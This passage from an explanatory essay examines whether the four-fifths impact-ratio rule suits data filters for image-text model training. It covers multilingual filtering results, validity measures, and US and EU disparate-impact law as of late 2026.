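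The team's results also suggest that a filter can pass the four-fifths rule comfortably and still make a model less fair. The team ran both methods on a smaller collection with human labels for gender presentation. People whom the labelers did not see as masculine made up 32.92% of the data before filtering, 31.91% after SemDeDup and 32.29% after FairDeDup. These shares imply impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.97, so both methods pass easily. In the LAION experiment, however, the worst gender gap was 14% larger for the model trained on data filtered by SemDeDup than for the model trained on all the data. The two experiments used different images, so this evidence is indirect.

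### Filters that keep more languages

Pouget and colleagues also tried several ways to combine English-only data with translated data. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on landmarks.

| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| All languages, translated into English | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Equal mix of the two | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| Translated, then English-only for the last sixth of training | 70.3% | 45.9% |
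| Translated for the first sixth, then English-only | 70.9% | 44.8% |

The equal mix scores 4.5 points higher than English-only training on landmarks and 0.7 points lower on ImageNet. Switching to English near the end of training loses almost nothing on ImageNet and gains about 2 points on landmarks. The last option is the only one that beats English-only training on both tests, but only by a little. The landmark test has only 1,542 images, so a gain of one point is about 15 more correct answers. The best choice depends on how much accuracy a developer may give up and still call the performance equal, and neither the math nor the experiment determines that amount.

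*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reported more favorable results. It translated web captions into English before filtering and kept many more pairs originally in other languages. Results improved on ImageNet, on retrieval and on DataComp's 38-test average, so there was no trade-off on these measures. ImageNet accuracy fell for Pouget's team, however. Filtering after translation may not explain the difference, because Pouget's team also tried a quality filter that removed about 60% of the pairs, and English-only data still did better on ImageNet. The source of the web data or the details of training may explain it instead.

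A developer could also set a separate cutoff for each language. In Hong and colleagues' audit, the CLIP filter kept 48% of English captions and 20% of the others. To keep 30% of the pool and reach a ratio of 0.80, the developer could set cutoffs that keep about 34.4% of English pairs and 27.6% of the others. In DataComp's full pool, this would replace roughly 600 million English pairs with as many pairs in other languages, all with lower CLIP scores than the pairs they replaced.

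Whether this swap would hurt the model depends on why those scores are low. If the captions are bad, the model will learn less from them. If they are good but CLIP cannot process them, the swap should help, and a multilingual scoring model would be a better solution than a lower cutoff. Such a model need not be much worse at English. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025), scores from a multilingual CLIP model had the second-highest agreement with human ratings of English captions among the models tested.

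Several recent projects filter each language separately, although none of them isolates the effect of the cutoff:

- *Meta CLIP 2*, presented in 2025, balances the topics within each language to resemble those in the English data. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 81.3%, compared with 80.5% for an English-only version. This took a very large model and 2.3 times as many training examples, and a smaller model still lost accuracy in English.
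- *ÜberWeb* (2026), by the data curation company DatologyAI, reports that customized filtering for each language improved results in that language by up to 16.9% in relative terms. Filtering the other languages also improved English results by an average of 1.2%. The comparison is with unfiltered data, so it does not show that separate filters beat a single shared one, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.
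- *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) shows a practical cost of strict filtering in languages with less data. Keeping only 10% of the Arabic text left so little that the researchers had to copy it ten times to train even a small model.

### Why 0.80 is a poor target

Raghavan and Kim accept that comparing selection rates can push companies to look for equally accurate models with less adverse impact. But they warn developers against making the ratio itself a goal during development. A model that selects people at random has no validity, yet passes any test that compares selection rates. A developer can also instruct a training algorithm to find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. The algorithm then makes trade-offs that an expert would otherwise have to consider, and the developer may never learn what caused the disparity.

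For a data filter, an invented example shows how little a ratio of 0.80 can mean. A pool has 1,000 images of men and 1,000 of women, and human reviewers find that 400 in each group have a caption that describes the picture well. The filter keeps 300 images of men, 270 of them with good captions, and 200 images of women, 180 of them with good captions. The impact ratio is 0.67. Here are four ways to raise it to 0.80:

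| Change | Women's kept images with good captions | Share of women's well-captioned images that the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None (ratio 0.67) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Drop 50 images of men | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Add 40 images of women with useless captions | 180 of 240 (75%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Add 40 well-captioned images of women, all in swimwear | 220 of 240 (92%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
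| Add 40 well-captioned images of women in varied settings | 220 of 240 (92%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |

Dropping images of men helps nobody, and adding useless captions makes the data about women worse. The swimwear photos score as well as the varied ones on every measure in the table, but they could teach an image generator a stereotype. An auditor has to look at what the images show to catch this. FairDeDup reduces a similar risk by balancing each cluster separately, so that extra pictures of female nurses cannot make up for missing pictures of female doctors.

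Raghavan and Kim propose adding three measures to the audits done before a model is used. Each compares the model's predictions with a known outcome, which for this filter could be the reviewers' judgment of each caption.

**Predictive validity** is how accurate the model is overall. In the original example, 450 of the 500 kept images have good captions, so the filter's precision is 90%. It keeps 450 of the 800 well-captioned images, so its recall is 56%.

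**Differential validity** means that a filter's accuracy differs between groups. Precision is 90% for both men and women, but recall is 67.5% for men and 45% for women. The filter misses many more of the well-captioned images of women than of men, so caption quality cannot justify the disparity. If only 267 of the women's images were well captioned, recall would be about 67% for both groups. The ratio would still be 0.67, but the disparity would reflect a shortage of well-captioned images of women, so changing the cutoff would be the wrong fix.

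**Subgroup calibration** is whether items with the same score are equally likely to be good in different groups. If 70% of English captions with a score of 0.28 are good, about 70% of Basque captions with that score should be good too. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) gives a reason to check calibration across languages. It tested multilingual CLIP models in thirteen languages on locating things in images. In languages with little training data, the models more often focused on the wrong part of the image, but their peak similarity scores stayed about as high. A filter based on those scores would miss the errors, and lowering its cutoff for these languages could let in more of them.

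These measures are reliable only if the judgments behind them are accurate. Reviewers who misread captions in African American English, for instance, could make a biased filter look accurate. Raghavan and Kim therefore recommend keeping the comparison of selection rates, which does not depend on quality labels, alongside the new measures. They also recommend that developers document how they defined the outcome and where their data came from.

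## What the result means in law

A data filter with an impact ratio of 0.5 does not violate Title VII, because the statute governs decisions about workers and job applicants, while the filter selects images and web pages. The Supreme Court has also accepted disparate impact claims under federal laws on housing and age discrimination at work, but those laws don't cover the choice of training data either.

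### The route through a hiring tool

A filter could matter in an employment case if an employer used a tool trained on the filtered data. Suppose a company ranks résumés with a language model, and a filter removed most pages in African American English from the model's training data. If the model ranks Black applicants lower, they could challenge the company's use of it.

The claimant would first have to compare the rates at which the tool selects the company's applicants from each group. The filter's own ratio can't replace this comparison. If the tool selects 25% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.96 and the claimant probably has no case, even if the filter's ratio was 0.14. With rates of 25% and 15%, the ratio is 0.60, which is good initial evidence for the claimant even if the filter's ratio was 1. The claimant wouldn't need to trace the gap back to the filter,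 because Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as one practice when its elements can't be separated for analysis, which is often true of a trained model.

The employer could then defend the tool by showing that it is job related. Higher benchmark scores from filtering would be weak evidence, since a model's accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how well it predicts who will be a good accountant.

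The filter becomes directly relevant at the last step, where the claimant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, which could be the same tool trained on differently filtered data. Someone would have to train that version and show that it meets the employer's needs. This is expensive, and the vendor may be the only one with the data.

The defendant would normally be the employer. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a case proceed against Workday, which sells applicant screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. A curator who published a dataset years earlier would be much harder to hold liable. None of the audits described above traces a filter's effects to a hiring decision, so this kind of claim is still hypothetical.

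### Federal enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies have largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and other agencies to give these claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on July 31, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

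The four-fifths rule was still in the federal regulations in early December 2026, but the Guidelines that contain it are close to withdrawal. The EEOC and the Justice Department each sent a rule rescinding them for White House review on October 16, 2026. Both rules were still pending on December 4, according to the government's public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC had not opened its rule for public comment and planned to finish it in November, with the rule taking effect in January 2027. A separate proposal to end the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements must go through public comment.

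In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also announced that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims "in any context". This could matter more for AI products outside hiring, because Section 5 of the FTC Act covers unfair and deceptive business practices generally. The agency said that neither Section 5 nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, authorizes such claims. It also loosened the terms of three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. It will still bring claims of intentional discrimination in lending. The advocacy group Free Press disputes the FTC's reading of the credit law in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*.

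None of this changes Title VII. Neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law that Congress passed, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. Workers can still sue employers and states can still enforce their own laws, but both can expect little help from federal agencies. Withdrawing the Guidelines could even hurt some employers, because they can still be sued but lose the standard method for proving that a test is job related. Courts may keep using that method, but nobody knows yet.

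### The government's reasons and the replies

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution has never guaranteed equal outcomes, only equal treatment. An employer who can be liable for a gap in outcomes has a reason to close it by taking race into account, which is itself discrimination. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so this pressure is constant. The Office argues that the government, which can't discriminate by race itself, also can't push employers to do so.

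The Office would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and it would make each step harder for the claimant:

- The claimant must show that the specific practice caused the gap, both when filing the case and at trial.
- The employer only has to show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Common requirements, such as aptitude tests, are presumed to be job related.
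- The claimant's alternative must work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The last requirement would be very hard to meet for a hiring tool trained on filtered data. Mixing in translated captions usually made the models that Pouget's team trained slightly less accurate on ImageNet, and an employer could reject a fairer hiring tool over a loss that small.

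The Office also considers the Guidelines' validation rules far too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study showing that test scores predict job performance.

*EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes a reply that a group of former EEOC officials, including two former chairs, published on July 1. The officials note that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, regardless of motive. They criticize the Office for relying on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and for giving no evidence that the law pushes employers into race-based decisions. They also think disparate impact is one of the few legal rules that make employers check automated hiring tools. Civil rights groups add, in a joint explainer published in Ms. Magazine's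 *Another Blow to Women's Equality at Work* (2026), that a gap alone does not make an employer liable, because the employer can still justify the practice.

The government has a reasonable point about incentives, but its reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The requirements that the Office presumes to be job related include aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the same two that the Supreme Court ruled against in that case. The Office responds that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, although the lower courts had found none. The 1991 amendments also put the burden of showing job-relatedness on the employer. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects future legal challenges to use the Office's arguments, so courts will probably have to settle the question.

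### Rules in New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 requires impact ratios, but for hiring tools. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

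The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 without violating it. Using the median score as the cutoff can hide a disparity among top candidates, because the same small gap in scores usually gives a lower ratio at a stricter cutoff. The audit covers the tool's results, so the auditor doesn't have to examine how anyone filtered the training data.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers training data for "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for recruiting and selecting workers. The company that provides such a system must examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. These duties extend to data preparation, including cleaning, so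 they plausibly cover quality filters.

Article 10 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule or set any other threshold. A provider could compare groups' pass rates when it examines its data for bias, but a ratio above 0.8 wouldn't prove compliance. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary image generator is not one just because its training data left out some groups.

The 2024 text of the Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could help with the missing group labels that make filters hard to audit. Under that text, Article 10 would start to apply to hiring systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and moving the permission for sensitive data to a new article that would cover other AI systems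 too. A provider should check the latest amended text before relying on either date.

### Changing a filter by group

A developer who finds a disparity might want to fix it by lowering the filter's cutoff for one group. The Supreme Court ruled on a similar choice under US employment law in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

New Haven, Connecticut, used written exams to decide which firefighters to promote. On the captain exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed (64%), compared with 3 of 8 Black candidates and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates (37.5% each). The impact ratio was 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Mostly white firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued.

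The Court ruled against the city, five to four. It held that an employer can take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Exam results that failed the four-fifths rule did not meet this standard without strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that the city had turned down an equally good and less discriminatory alternative. The Court left open whether meeting this standard would satisfy the Constitution.

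The Court allowed employers to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, but changing the results by race after people have taken it is much harder to defend. Title VII also bans using different cutoff scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests.

Replacing a CLIP filter with a better multilingual model is like redesigning a promotion test, since the same rule still applies to every item. Giving images of women a lower cutoff than images of men is more like changing the test results by group. But the analogy is loose, because the firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for months and lost a chance at promotion, while nobody loses a job when a filter drops a photo. *Ricci* therefore doesn't prohibit separate cutoffs in a data filter.

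There is still a practical reason to prefer redesigning the filter over setting a separate cutoff for each group. Separate cutoffs require a group label for each item, and these labels are usually guesses, so the filter can apply the wrong cutoff to mislabeled items.

The legal risk is greater if the data will train a hiring tool. Rebalancing the training data before anyone applies looks like the kind of design work that *Ricci* allows. But the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that follows one view could be breaking the law under the other.

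### Should anyone use the four-fifths rule outside employment?

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists took one part of a legal process and gave it the name of the whole. They trace the problem to a definition under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if

Pr(YES | minority) / Pr(YES | majority) ≤ 0.8

where YES is the favorable outcome. In court, that ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and it leaves out the rest of the legal test. Popular software toolkits for checking AI fairness now include the metric, which makes it easy to calculate without knowing any of this.

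The definition also changed the rule itself. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the metric compares a minority with the majority. These can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| Group | Selection rate | Ratio to the highest rate | Ratio to the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 20% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Minority A | 30% | 1 | 1.50 |
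| Minority B | 18% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The original rule flags both the majority and minority B, but the metric flags neither. This could easily happen with a data filter. In Hong and colleagues' audit, most of the labeled faces were white, but white faces had the second-lowest pass rate, so comparing every other group with them would have hidden most of the gaps.

Watkins and colleagues are right about the law, and applying the four-fifths rule to training data takes it even further from employment selection, its original setting. Using the rule also assumes that being selected benefits the person, which is doubtful when a filter keeps someone's photo without their consent.

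The ratio can still be a useful screening statistic if nobody claims that it has legal meaning. The agencies used it to decide which employers to look at more closely, and an auditor with dozens of groups and several filters also has to decide where to look first. But there is no particular reason to use 0.8 as the threshold for training data. A developer worried about a group that is already scarce in the pool could reasonably use 0.9 instead.

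This reply holds only if auditors report the result carefully. An auditor can accurately write that captions in other languages passed DataComp's CLIP filter at 0.42 times the rate of English captions. An auditor who writes that the filter is therefore illegal, or that a filter with a ratio of 0.85 is legally safe, would be making the mistake that Watkins and colleagues describe.
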